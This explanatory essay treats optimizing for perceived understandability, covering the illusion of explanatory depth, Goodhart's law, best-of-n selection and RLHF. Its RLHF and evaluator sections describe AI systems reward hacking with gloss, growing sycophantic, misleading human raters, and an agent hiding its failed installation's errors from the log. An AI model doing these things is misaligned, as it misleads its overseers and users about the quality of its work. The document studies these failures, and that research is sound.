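# Optimizing for perceived understandability and the illusion of comprehension

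## Understanding something and feeling that one understands it

Optimizing for perceived understandability means choosing, rewarding or training things according to how understandable people find them. A university does this when it promotes lecturers whose students rate them as clear, and an AI company does it when it trains a chatbot towards answers that people prefer to read. Both rely on people's judgments that they understood something. People can make that judgment sincerely and still be wrong, an error that education researchers call an illusion of understanding.

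In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) made a seven-and-a-half-minute physics video that introduces energy through four properties: it changes form, it moves from place to place, it becomes less useful along the way, and its total amount stays the same. Its examples include a bicycle lamp that runs on a dynamo and a diver who climbs a platform. The viewers, who were training to teach in German primary schools, rated statements such as "the video was easy to understand" on a five-point scale. Some of them then had to apply the four properties to a car driving up a hill with friction.

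A student might give the video full marks for clarity and then write that friction destroys part of the car's energy, when friction actually turns that energy into heat. The student has just heard that energy is neither created nor destroyed and could probably recite the rule, but can't apply it to a car.

### Artifacts, observers and two kinds of understanding

The video is an *artifact*, which is anything a person or system produces for others to read, use or learn from. Texts, programs, proofs, game strategies and research papers are also artifacts. The student is the *observer*, the one who has to understand the artifact. An AI model can also be an observer.

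*Felt understanding* is the observer's own report or sense of having understood. *Tested understanding* is what the observer can do afterwards: explain the artifact, predict what comes next, find errors, solve new cases. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer make nearly the same distinction. They treat the "belief of understanding" as neutral, since it may well be accurate, and call it an illusion only when it is wrong. They therefore needed both a rating scale and a separate 20-question test about energy, with examples that did not come from the video, to detect an illusion.

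Their definition also covers the less obvious case of a learner who follows a false explanation perfectly and believes it. The learner's sense of having followed the explanation is accurate, in a narrow way, but the belief that it is correct is an illusion. This matters wherever people judge answers that may be wrong. The *false acceptance rate* (some papers call it the false positive rate) is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judge to be right. If evaluators accept 12 out of 40 wrong answers, it is 30 percent.

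*Legibility* is how easily an observer can follow an artifact and check it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that researchers use the word in conflicting ways. The main conflict is between asking a judge how easy something is to follow and testing whether an observer can actually follow and check it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure the first kind, *judged legibility*, in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They have a language model grade the reasoning that another model writes before its answer, from 0 for gibberish to 4 for text that a human user could follow with ease. They state that the grade does not measure whether the reasoning is correct, so a flawed argument can earn a 4 if it is easy to follow.

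Roytburg and colleagues test legibility by cutting off a strong model's reasoning at successive points, giving each fragment to a weaker model, and recording whether the weaker model can finish the problem. A fragment that already contains the answer would help even if its reasoning were hard to follow, so they also ran the analysis on fragments from before the answer appears. This is *measured legibility* for an AI observer, and what helps a small language model may not help a person.

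A less standard term is *gloss*, which means whatever in an artifact raises felt understanding without raising tested understanding. The mathematician Terence Tao describes a likely instance in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). When people write up a proof, they tend to leave signs of which parts gave them trouble, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma, or a paragraph that has plainly been rewritten several times. Readers can use these signs to see where to slow down. An AI system can remove them along with the typos, so that the routine steps and the hard ones look equally easy, and the result is "easy to read and hard to learn from". Tao is arguing from experience and reports no measurements. Good style is not the same as gloss, since removing a typo or an awkward phrase may help a reader learn and so raise both kinds of understanding. Whether a feature counts as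 gloss depends on the observer and the test, so it can't be judged from the page alone.

### Why anyone selects for legibility

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, that he had produced with an AI model. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They also looked forward to work that would help explain the new ideas. Alpöge had published no companion paper in ordinary language, as Landymore reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

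So mathematicians could know that the theorem was true without knowing why. But an AI had proved a weaker statement a month earlier, and human experts had made sense of that proof by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Three months before Alpöge's release, Tao argued that mathematicians want more from a proof than confirmation that the theorem is true. They want to absorb its ideas, use them elsewhere and eventually teach them, so a proof that no human can explain should count as incomplete even when a computer has verified it. As a rule of thumb, he proposed that journals not publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, correct, expert-level talk about it. This is close to a demand for tested understanding, but an audience still has to judge whether the talk was clear, and a polished talk can also make listeners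 overestimate how much they understood.

Most artifacts have no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs. No program can verify that a medical explanation or a policy proposal is sound, so people check these largely by following the reasoning. They therefore depend on legibility for some of the assurance that a proof checker provides in mathematics. If readers only feel that they follow the reasoning, they miss errors.

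AI oversight is another motive. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that people can direct an inventive AI system only if they at least partly understand the significance of what it makes. This becomes harder as the artifacts grow more complex. One remedy they consider is to prefer systems whose design promotes explanation, or whose goal is to teach the people who observe them. A developer who does this needs a way to tell whether the teaching works.

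### Learnability as falling prediction error

Hughes and colleagues developed an exact account of what it would mean for the teaching to work, though for a different purpose. They study open-endedness, a system's capacity to keep producing new and interesting things, as biological evolution and human technology do. They define a system as *open-ended* for an observer if and only if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both *novel* and *learnable*.

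Number the artifacts in the order in which they appear. An observer who has seen the first t of them tries to predict a later one, number T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction, and E[ℓ(t, T)] for its expected value, which averages over chance. The system is learnable if

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

In words: the more of the earlier artifacts the observer has seen, the better the observer predicts any given later one. Novelty holds the observer's knowledge fixed and looks further ahead. For every t and every T > t there must be some T′ > T with

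E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

However much the observer knows today, something less predictable is always still to come.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a research student who reads another laboratory's papers. In a version with invented numbers, the student tries to predict the results in the laboratory's tenth paper, where an error of 0 means exactly right and 1 means hopeless. The expected error is 0.8 after three papers, 0.5 after six and 0.3 after nine, so the student has learned something about the tenth paper from the earlier ones. The laboratory's output is learnable for this student if every additional paper lowers the expected error on every later one in this way.

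Neither novelty nor learnability is enough alone. Random static on a television is learnable, but it offers nothing new once a viewer has grasped how it behaves. A television that keeps switching between arbitrary, unrelated channels stays novel, but the channels so far don't help the viewer predict the next one. The choice of observer matters just as much. A professional Go player can learn from a superhuman Go program's games for longer than an average player can, because the program's style eventually becomes too strange for the average player to learn from.

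A single extra artifact that fails to help breaks the condition, though Hughes and colleagues mention a looser version that only requires such failures to be improbable. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt the idea in *Position*, restating both inequalities in terms of a predictive state that the observer updates after each artifact. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) instead defines open-endedness by whether ever better performance keeps requiring new information, at a rate that does not approach zero.

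The learnability condition depends on how well the observer predicts the artifacts, not on the observer's opinion of them. Prediction experiments take effort, though, so it is tempting to ask people instead. Hughes and colleagues say one could measure open-endedness for humans by how well humans predict the system, but they also suggest collecting direct human feedback on how novel and learnable the artifacts are, or using a language model as the judge.

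Understanding something and feeling that one understands it are different quantities. In the earlier example of the student, suppose the laboratory starts to open each paper with a beautifully written summary. The student now rates every paper 5 out of 5 for clarity, but the expected error on the tenth paper stays at 0.8 no matter how many of the others the student has read. Judged by its ratings, the laboratory teaches very well, even though the student has learned nothing as measured by prediction error. People can also learn a lot from papers they find unclear. Tao recalls that when he was young, he fought through the papers of the mathematician Jean Bourgain in great frustration, and came to understand Bourgain's way of thinking by doing so. He would presumably have given those papers a low clarity rating at the time.

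Prediction error is also an imperfect measure of understanding. It depends on which features the observer tries to predict, so a student who learned to predict only the typeface of each paper would reduce their error without understanding the physics. Someone may also predict what a program will output without being able to find the bug in it. Tested understanding therefore includes explaining, finding errors and solving new cases as well as predicting.

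### How judgments get into training

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, turns people's judgments into a training signal for language models. Developers start with a model that can already answer questions. They have it write two or more answers to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer.

Human raters are too slow to judge every answer in a long training run, so developers train another model to imitate their judgments. This *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score. Usually, the difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance for either answer, and a one-point lead means about 73 percent for the higher-scoring answer.

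The next stage is optimization, which doesn't require a human to read anything. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its original version.

One rater may look up every fact, and another may go by which answer felt clearer, but the reward model learns only from their choices. Those choices are a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, which might be a correct answer or a user who has understood something. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without achieving what the developers wanted it to track. Gloss would be one way to do this, and it could happen without anyone intending to deceive. If glossy answers win more comparisons than plain ones of equal substance, training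 will make gloss more common.

Judgments can select artifacts without any training. A writer asks a chatbot for five drafts and keeps the one that reads best. A company keeps the version of its product that gets more thumbs-up ratings from users. Students rate courses, and departments consult the ratings when deciding who teaches next year. Peer reviewers recommend some manuscripts and reject others, and authors learn what reviewers like. The judges differ greatly in expertise and in how long they take, from a second to press a button to perhaps days for a careful review. The number of candidates also differs, which matters for the mathematics of selecting on a proxy.

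### The question and the evidence

Selecting or training on people's judgments that they understand could produce artifacts that seem understandable but aren't, though perhaps not to a great extent. Felt and tested understanding are presumably related, since otherwise there would be little reason to collect ratings, and in ordinary life a clear explanation is often a good one. Tao makes a parallel point about mathematics, where solving problems, building theories and training students have historically advanced together, so that any one of them could serve as a proxy for the others. He worries that optimizing heavily for one will weaken its connection to the rest. Similarly, it is unclear how closely felt understanding still tracks tested understanding once explanations are selected for their ratings.

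An ideal study would compare artifacts shaped by selection with similar ones that were not, and would measure both felt and tested understanding in the same observers. Actual research tends to address only part of the problem. Theorists can derive what selection on an imperfect judgment would do, given assumptions about the judge's errors. Psychologists can change one feature of a text and see whether felt and tested understanding change together. They also study the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to believe that they understand how something works better than they can explain it, and *processing fluency*, the ease of taking something in, which people use as a cue to truth and quality. These experiments examine the judge and usually involve no optimization.

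Classroom studies compare ratings with exam results for real students, but with less experimental control. User studies of AI explanations can establish whether an explanation helps people catch a system's mistakes or only makes them more comfortable with it. Training experiments on language models address the question most directly, because researchers apply the selection themselves and can compare the same model before and after. The results may hold only for the models, tasks and raters used. Observational studies of deployed chatbots cover large numbers of real users but seldom allow a clean comparison. Because AI systems now write papers, researchers can also study the question in peer review, where the judges have expertise, time and an explicit duty to look for errors.

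## Theory: what happens when artifacts are selected by judged clarity

Suppose a writer asks a chatbot for n drafts of an explanation and a reader rates each one for clarity. Call the rating J. The simplest assumption is that it is a sum,

J = U + G,

where U is the understanding that the draft conveys and G is its gloss. A good test of the reader would measure U. The writer sees only J, and keeps the draft with the highest one.

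All quantities are on one scale with averages of zero, so U = 1 means that a draft conveys one unit more understanding than the average draft. Let U and G be independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with standard deviations σ_U and σ_G. Independence means that glossy drafts are neither better nor worse than plain ones at conveying understanding.

### The best of a hundred drafts

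The highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, M_n standard deviations above the mean. M_n is about 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. It grows slowly, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard bound: M_n is never more than √(2 log n). The winning draft's expected rating is therefore

E[J] = M_n √(σ_U² + σ_G²).

A high rating is evidence of high understanding and also of high gloss, in proportion to how much each one varies. The winner's expected rating splits accordingly:

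E[U] = M_n σ_U² / √(σ_U² + σ_G²)

E[G] = M_n σ_G² / √(σ_U² + σ_G²).

With a hundred drafts and standard deviations of 1 for both understanding and gloss, the winner's expected rating is about 3.55, half of which is gloss. If the standard deviation of gloss is 2 instead, the expected rating rises to 5.61, of which 1.12 is understanding and 4.49 is gloss.

| Drafts | Equal spread: U | Equal spread: G | Gloss twice as spread: U | Gloss twice as spread: G |
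|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

In every case in this table, selection raises understanding, and more drafts raise it further. But the ratings overstate the gain. They also rank the two pools in the wrong order, since the glossier pool yields the higher winning rating but the worse explanation. A writer who could select on U directly would get 2.51 from a hundred drafts in either pool.

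Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. A writer who knew both spreads could correct for this by discounting the ratings. In the equal-spread case, a draft rated 3.55 would have an expected true value of 1.77. The correction would make the writer's expectations more accurate but wouldn't change which draft they chose, because discounting every rating by the same factor leaves the same draft ranked first.

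An error that is the same for every draft does not affect which one is selected. If readers add two points to every draft's score, the ranking stays the same, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. Gloss therefore affects selection only if some drafts have more of it than others.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually call this Goodhart's law and say more bluntly that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the table above, the rating loses only some of its value as a measure and remains a useful target.

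David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists them. The hundred drafts illustrate *regressional* Goodhart, where the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting on the proxy also selects for some of the error. In *extremal* Goodhart, the relation between proxy and goal changes at values far outside the ordinary range. In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, authors who understand their subject may write short sentences, but shortening sentences won't give anyone that understanding. In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone deliberately games the proxy.

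Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of heavy selection. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the human and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then selected a language model's answers by the smaller models' scores. As selection increased, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and later fell.

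For best-of-n selection, the true score closely followed the formula

true score = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from what the model would normally write. (It is the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n, so the best of a hundred has d of about 1.9.) Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000.

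The simple model of drafts accounts for the αd term, a gain roughly proportional to d, but not the −βd² term, which eventually lowers the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the second term mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, even at lengths where extra words no longer help.

But the ground truth in Gao and colleagues' experiment was itself a reward model's output, so the experiment covers only the gap between a reward model and the judgments it imitates. It leaves out the gap between people's judgments and what those people actually wanted, which includes cases where gloss fools a human judge. Gao and colleagues name this omission as their main limitation.

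### How understanding can stall or fall

Selecting on an imperfect proxy doesn't necessarily reduce the true value. Khalaf and colleagues describe four patterns as selection gets stronger: the true value may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the model of drafts, understanding falls only under an additional assumption.

One candidate is gloss that comes at the expense of substance. An explainer with a single page may spend a paragraph on a vivid analogy and drop the exception that the reader will need tomorrow. U and G are then negatively correlated, and the winner's expected understanding becomes

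E[U] = M_n (σ_U² + cov(U, G)) / σ_J,

where cov(U, G) is their covariance and σ_J is the standard deviation of the ratings. If the covariance is below −σ_U², this is negative. The top-rated draft then conveys less than one picked at random, and asking for more drafts makes matters worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the same numerator for a related case, in which one keeps everything that scores above a high threshold. Their lemma assumes that the goal varies more than the error. Under that assumption the numerator can't be negative, so a fall requires gloss to vary more than understanding does.

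If σ_U = 1, σ_G = 2 and the correlation is −0.75, the winner of a hundred drafts has an expected U of −0.89 and an expected G of 4.43. Its expected rating is 3.55, the same as in the equal-spread case, where the expected U was 1.77. The whole distribution of ratings is identical in the two cases, so the writer can't tell from ratings alone which one applies.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the same trade-off without randomness. A person cares about several attributes, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and an optimizer works on a proxy that omits at least one. In their example, the designer of a recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total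 of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, an optimizer that counts only revenue and engagement would give each of them about 7.1 and the other two nothing, for a total of about 14.

They prove that whenever such a process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They also give conditions under which the person eventually ends up worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. These conditions are strong. In particular, some omitted attribute must be able to fall very far. The result also applies only to attributes that the proxy ignores entirely, so it would cover readers who never notice whether an explanation states its exceptions, but not readers who notice a little.

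Selecting for extreme gloss can also eliminate the gain, even if gloss doesn't reduce substance. A heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of personal wealth, produces extreme values much more often than a bell curve does. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if an independent error has a heavy enough tail compared with the true value, selecting for ever higher scores brings the expected true value back to the average. An extremely high rating almost certainly comes from one extreme value of G, which carries no information about U. With lighter-tailed error, the expected true value grows without limit if true value has no upper bound. The reward models they tested appeared light-tailed, which suggests that the models' errors were too. They caution that the theorem requires errors to be independent of true value, and real errors probably are not.

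Understanding presumably has an upper bound, since a reader can't do better than grasp the whole explanation. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-n selection with such a bound. If the rating error is independent and normal, selection still pushes the true value towards the bound, after which any further rise in the ratings reflects error rather than better understanding. With Laplace error, which has somewhat fatter tails than normal error, the true value levels off below the bound. With heavy-tailed error, it falls back to the average.

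In the worst of their cases, the rating error is normally distributed but varies more among poor candidates than among good ones. The extreme ratings then go to poor candidates, and selection can do worse than random choice. In one simulation of this failure, the ratings still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, where 1 is perfect, so a respectable average score offers little protection. With 64 candidates, about half the winners come from the top 1 percent of the ratings, which barely affects an average.

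Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, derive a rough turning point for answers that are simply right or wrong. Suppose that right answers have the higher mean score, μ_c against μ_w, but wrong answers have the larger spread, σ_w against σ_c. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²].

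If right answers lead by one point on average, n* is about 7 when the spread of wrong answers is half a point larger than that of right answers, and about 3,000 when it is a quarter of a point larger. So a modest difference in spread determines whether the problem shows up in ordinary use or almost never.

The two groups report different results for real reward models, though both could well be correct. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers to each problem and found that wrong answers often do have the larger spread, which they take as a sign that harmful over-selection is common. Gui and colleagues found few downturns, all in code generation. But most of their real-data tests used pools of 32 answers per prompt, and they stress that a curve still rising at the full pool size may turn down in a larger pool.

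### From a reader's judgment to a training reward

RLHF adds another step, because the optimizer maximizes a reward model's prediction of people's ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The *true reward* is what the developers want, such as a correct program. The *human reward* is how people with limited time rate the output. The *training proxy* is the automatic score that stands in for those people. In the terms of the model, the true reward is U, the human reward is J, and the training proxy is J plus the error in predicting J.

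A language model that exploits only the proxy's own mistakes will produce output that people can recognize as bad and reject. Exploiting errors that the proxy inherited from people is more dangerous, because people will approve the result. Wen and colleagues later tested for this in a training study with human evaluators.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when errors of this kind grow. Their subject is sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, which is plausibly a kind of gloss: a reader has little trouble following an answer that confirms what they already think. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Let q be the answer's rank among the model's possible answers, from 0 for the lowest reward to 1 for the highest. Choosing the best of n changes the rate of agreement by exactly

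n · cov(g, qⁿ⁻¹).

The formula holds for any feature of an answer. When n is large, qⁿ⁻¹ is close to zero except near the top of the ranking, so only the top-ranked answers have much effect on the result. Suppose the top tenth of answers have some feature and the rest don't. The best of ten answers then has the feature with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A feature that lowers the average reward can still become more common under strong selection if a few answers with it score extremely well.

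Shapira and colleagues then relate the reward to raters' preferences. For pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it, they average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, agreement earns more reward on average precisely when this number is positive. The number can be negative even if raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose they favor the agreeing answer 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten but 1 to 99 in the tenth. The average log-odds is then slightly negative, and weak optimization reduces sycophancy.

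In tests on public reward models, researchers planted a mistaken belief in every prompt and instructed a model to write answers that agreed with it and answers that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Best-of-n selection made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. Because the prompts and answers were constructed this way, the percentage doesn't apply to ordinary conversations.

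Full training can also respond more abruptly than selection among drafts. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that when several ways of answering earn nearly the same reward, a tiny change in the reward can switch the optimal behavior from one to another. If plain answers earn 0.80 and glossy ones 0.79, a bonus of 0.02 for gloss makes glossy answers optimal every time. Rewarding some randomness in the model's choices makes the switch more gradual but sacrifices some reward. Xu offers this abrupt switching as an explanation of what Wen and colleagues observed, but he fitted the explanation to their result afterwards.

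### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

So far, the reader could see the whole draft. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider competent evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did. These evaluators form a belief about the rest and rate the expected value given that belief.

In one of their examples, an AI agent has to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator reads a log of its work. The agent can add a command that discards any error messages from the harder installation. If the log shows nothing about that installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the errors. An evaluator who thinks it more likely that the agent skipped it will rate this log above one that shows an error message. Training on such ratings teaches the agent to hide errors.

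The general result rests on simple bookkeeping. Let the overestimation error be the average amount by which evaluators rate the agent's work above its true value, counting zero when they don't, and define the underestimation error likewise. Then

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation.

If the behavior that earns the best possible ratings is not truly the best, and the truly best behavior does not earn the best possible ratings, then the top-rated behavior looks better than the truly best one but is worse. Perceived quality minus true quality is therefore larger for the top-rated behavior, so the evaluator must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation* and the decrease in underestimation *overjustification*. The proof assumes that the evaluator always sees the same thing when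 the same events occur.

Overjustification leaves the evaluator better informed, but it takes time or effort away from other things. Lang and colleagues imagine a doctoral student who could describe the week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour with the advisor on it, leaving no time to plan what comes next. An explanation can similarly use up the reader's patience with detail meant to show how thorough it is.

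Building exactly what evaluators see and believe into the training process helps, though not always. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never produced the best behavior. A version that accounted for the evaluator's limited view produced it in three, one of them by luck. Some ambiguity can remain even with unlimited feedback, because evaluators can't express a preference between events that look the same to them.

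A reader who has the whole page but follows only half of it is in a similar position. The theorem would also apply to such a reader if they form a definite expectation about the other half. It is harder to apply to readers who don't notice that they missed anything.

### Clarity as a reason to stop checking

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout objects to treating the feeling of understanding as a mark of a good explanation. He attributes much of that feeling to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it is known. People who believed false theories also felt that they understood. Trout holds that an explanation is good because it describes the world accurately, whether or not it produces that feeling.

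In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), C. Thi Nguyen argues that because nobody can investigate everything, people use the feeling of clarity to decide when to stop. Real understanding makes it easier to sort things into categories, see connections and produce explanations. A system of ideas that gives people an exaggerated sense of this ease can therefore make them stop before they find its flaws. His examples are conspiracy theories and the simple numerical targets of bureaucracies. People who design such systems have an advantage over honest explainers because they don't have to be accurate.

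If Nguyen is right, gloss raises an argument's rating and also leads readers to check it less, because they stop once it feels clear. If one step of a ten-step argument is wrong and a reader checks steps in random order, stopping after one step instead of five lowers the chance of finding the error from 50 percent to 10 percent. Not being constrained by accuracy might also explain why wrong answers have more widely spread scores, as Yano and colleagues often found, although nobody has shown that it does.

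The feeling of understanding may usually be a fair guide, and if so, selecting by it works well in the model. If J and U have a correlation of 0.9, the draft with the highest J out of a hundred has an expected U of 2.26, close to the 2.51 expected from selecting directly on U.

If the feeling of understanding is usually right, that weakens Trout's argument more than Nguyen's. Trout can still say that the feeling doesn't *make* an explanation good, but he has much less reason to distrust it as evidence. Nguyen can accept the point, since people would have learned to ignore a signal that never tracked understanding, and a manipulator couldn't use it. The feeling is also usually right about the explanations people ordinarily meet, whereas heavy selection leads to unusual ones. Nguyen's argument does require that seeming clear be easier than producing understanding, at least for some people,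 because a manipulator has little to exploit if the easiest way to seem clear is to be clear.

### How large is gloss?

This theory doesn't predict how large gloss is. The formulas take σ_G and the covariance as inputs, and ratings alone aren't enough to estimate them, because very different pools of drafts can produce identical ratings. Estimating them requires both a rating and a test of the same artifact.

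Wen and colleagues report that students' judgments of whether a computer program was correct had a correlation of 0.49 with actual correctness and 0.63 with one another. If each judgment is the sum of correctness, an error that all students share, and an error peculiar to that student, then correctness accounts for 24 percent (0.49²) of the variance in judgments, the shared error for 39 percent, and the individual errors for 37 percent.

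Averaging over many students would cancel their individual quirks but leave the error they share. That error would be about 1.3 times as spread out as correctness, which falls between the two columns of the table. The calculation is loose because correctness is yes-or-no and does not follow a bell curve. It also rests on ten students, who had ten minutes per program and judged whether the code worked, not whether they understood it.

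## Experiments on how well people judge their own understanding

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale University, asked people to rate how well they understood zippers, flush toilets and other ordinary devices. The participants then wrote down how some of the devices worked, and afterwards they rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

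The illusion shows that people misjudge their own understanding even of things like zippers, which nobody designed to seem understandable. The experiments don't show what selecting for high ratings would add, because nobody used the ratings to choose or train anything.

### The 2002 procedure

Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes the instructions, which showed them, with pictures, what a 1, a 4 and a 7 would look like for a crossbow. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, according to Gaviria and Corredor's *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024).

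For four of the items, participants then wrote out the mechanism step by step, showing how each step causes the next. After that, they answered a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could get right. For a toilet, it might be what stops the tank from overflowing. Finally, they read an expert's explanation. Ylikoski (2009) reports in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that participants gave a new rating after each stage, and that each new rating concerned how well they had understood the item at the start. Learning from the expert's explanation therefore gave them no reason to raise their ratings again.

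Ratings dropped strongly over these stages, and many participants were shocked at how little they knew. The first experiment had only 16 participants, all Yale students. Johnson and colleagues later calculated an effect of 0.49 standard deviations from the next two experiments, and Gaviria and Corredor used this figure to plan their own. If ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of that size is a moderate correction that puts the average later rating at about the 31st percentile of the initial ones.

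The explanations were often thin. Keil (2010) notes in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that people who try to explain a cylinder lock, a toilet or a bicycle may come up with only one or two correct components.

### Why devices and not recipes

Rozenblit and Keil also tested people's knowledge of facts (capital cities), stories (movie plots) and procedures (how to cook pasta). The ratings for these fell little or not at all, which suggests that people don't simply overrate everything about themselves.

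Rozenblit and Keil's experiments support the case against trusting the feeling of understanding. Trout based his version of that case on research into general overconfidence, and Ylikoski points out that critics have attacked that research for its methods. Rozenblit and Keil make a narrower claim about explanations, and those criticisms don't apply to their experiments.

They suggested four causes. First, people can see many of the parts of a can opener or a bicycle. With the object in front of them, they can work out what moves what, and they mistake this for knowledge they have in memory. Second, people confuse levels of explanation. Someone who grasps what the brakes do for a car gets a rush of insight and may assume that they also understand the brake lines and brake pads. Third, explanations have no obvious end point, which makes it hard to test oneself, whereas a person who tries to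 name the capital of Peru either has an answer or doesn't. Fourth, people seldom explain how things work, so they have few past failures to learn from.

The wording of the question may contribute to people overrating their understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism. It gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker, who asks "How does this work?" because they want instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Similarly, a participant who rates their understanding of zippers a 6 may be thinking of how well they can close a jacket.

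People also seem to count what others know as part of their own understanding. Wilson describes a 2016 experiment in which Sloman and Rabb made up phenomena and asked people how well they understood them. People gave higher ratings when the description said that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easy to obtain.

Keil does not think this dependence on others is a defect. Scientists depend on others too. Most cognitive scientists who use brain scanners know little about how the signals are processed, but they have good reason to trust the people who do. Someone with a shallow grasp of a subject can do well by knowing whom to ask. This works only if the chain of people asked ends with someone who understands the subject, and if people can tell when they need to ask.

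Ylikoski is less optimistic about scientists. People stop looking for more information when they feel they understand (Nguyen's argument also relies on this), and researchers have fewer ways to correct that feeling than Rozenblit and Keil's participants did, since no expert can give them the right answer afterwards. Journals give detailed rules for presenting data and methods but hardly any for explanations. Ylikoski offers this as a hypothesis, without measurements of scientists. Some evidence does suggest that expertise doesn't cure the illusion, though. Gaviria and Corredor cite work by Fisher and Keil in which university graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics.

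Other proposed causes have less support. In earlier studies, Gaviria and Corredor found a larger illusion for historical and social topics that people think one should be able to explain. In a 2024 study of 255 college students, they did not find this effect for events from their country's history. Having to hold dot patterns and syllables in memory while rating themselves did not directly affect the students' illusion either. Students who did worse on the memory tasks showed a larger illusion, but that result came from an exploratory analysis.

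### Drawing a bicycle

A falling rating is an indirect measure, because it depends on people noticing that their explanation was poor. Researchers can also directly test what people know. Keil mentions that people may incorrectly connect even the parts they can name, and cites a 2006 study by the psychologist Rebecca Lawson.

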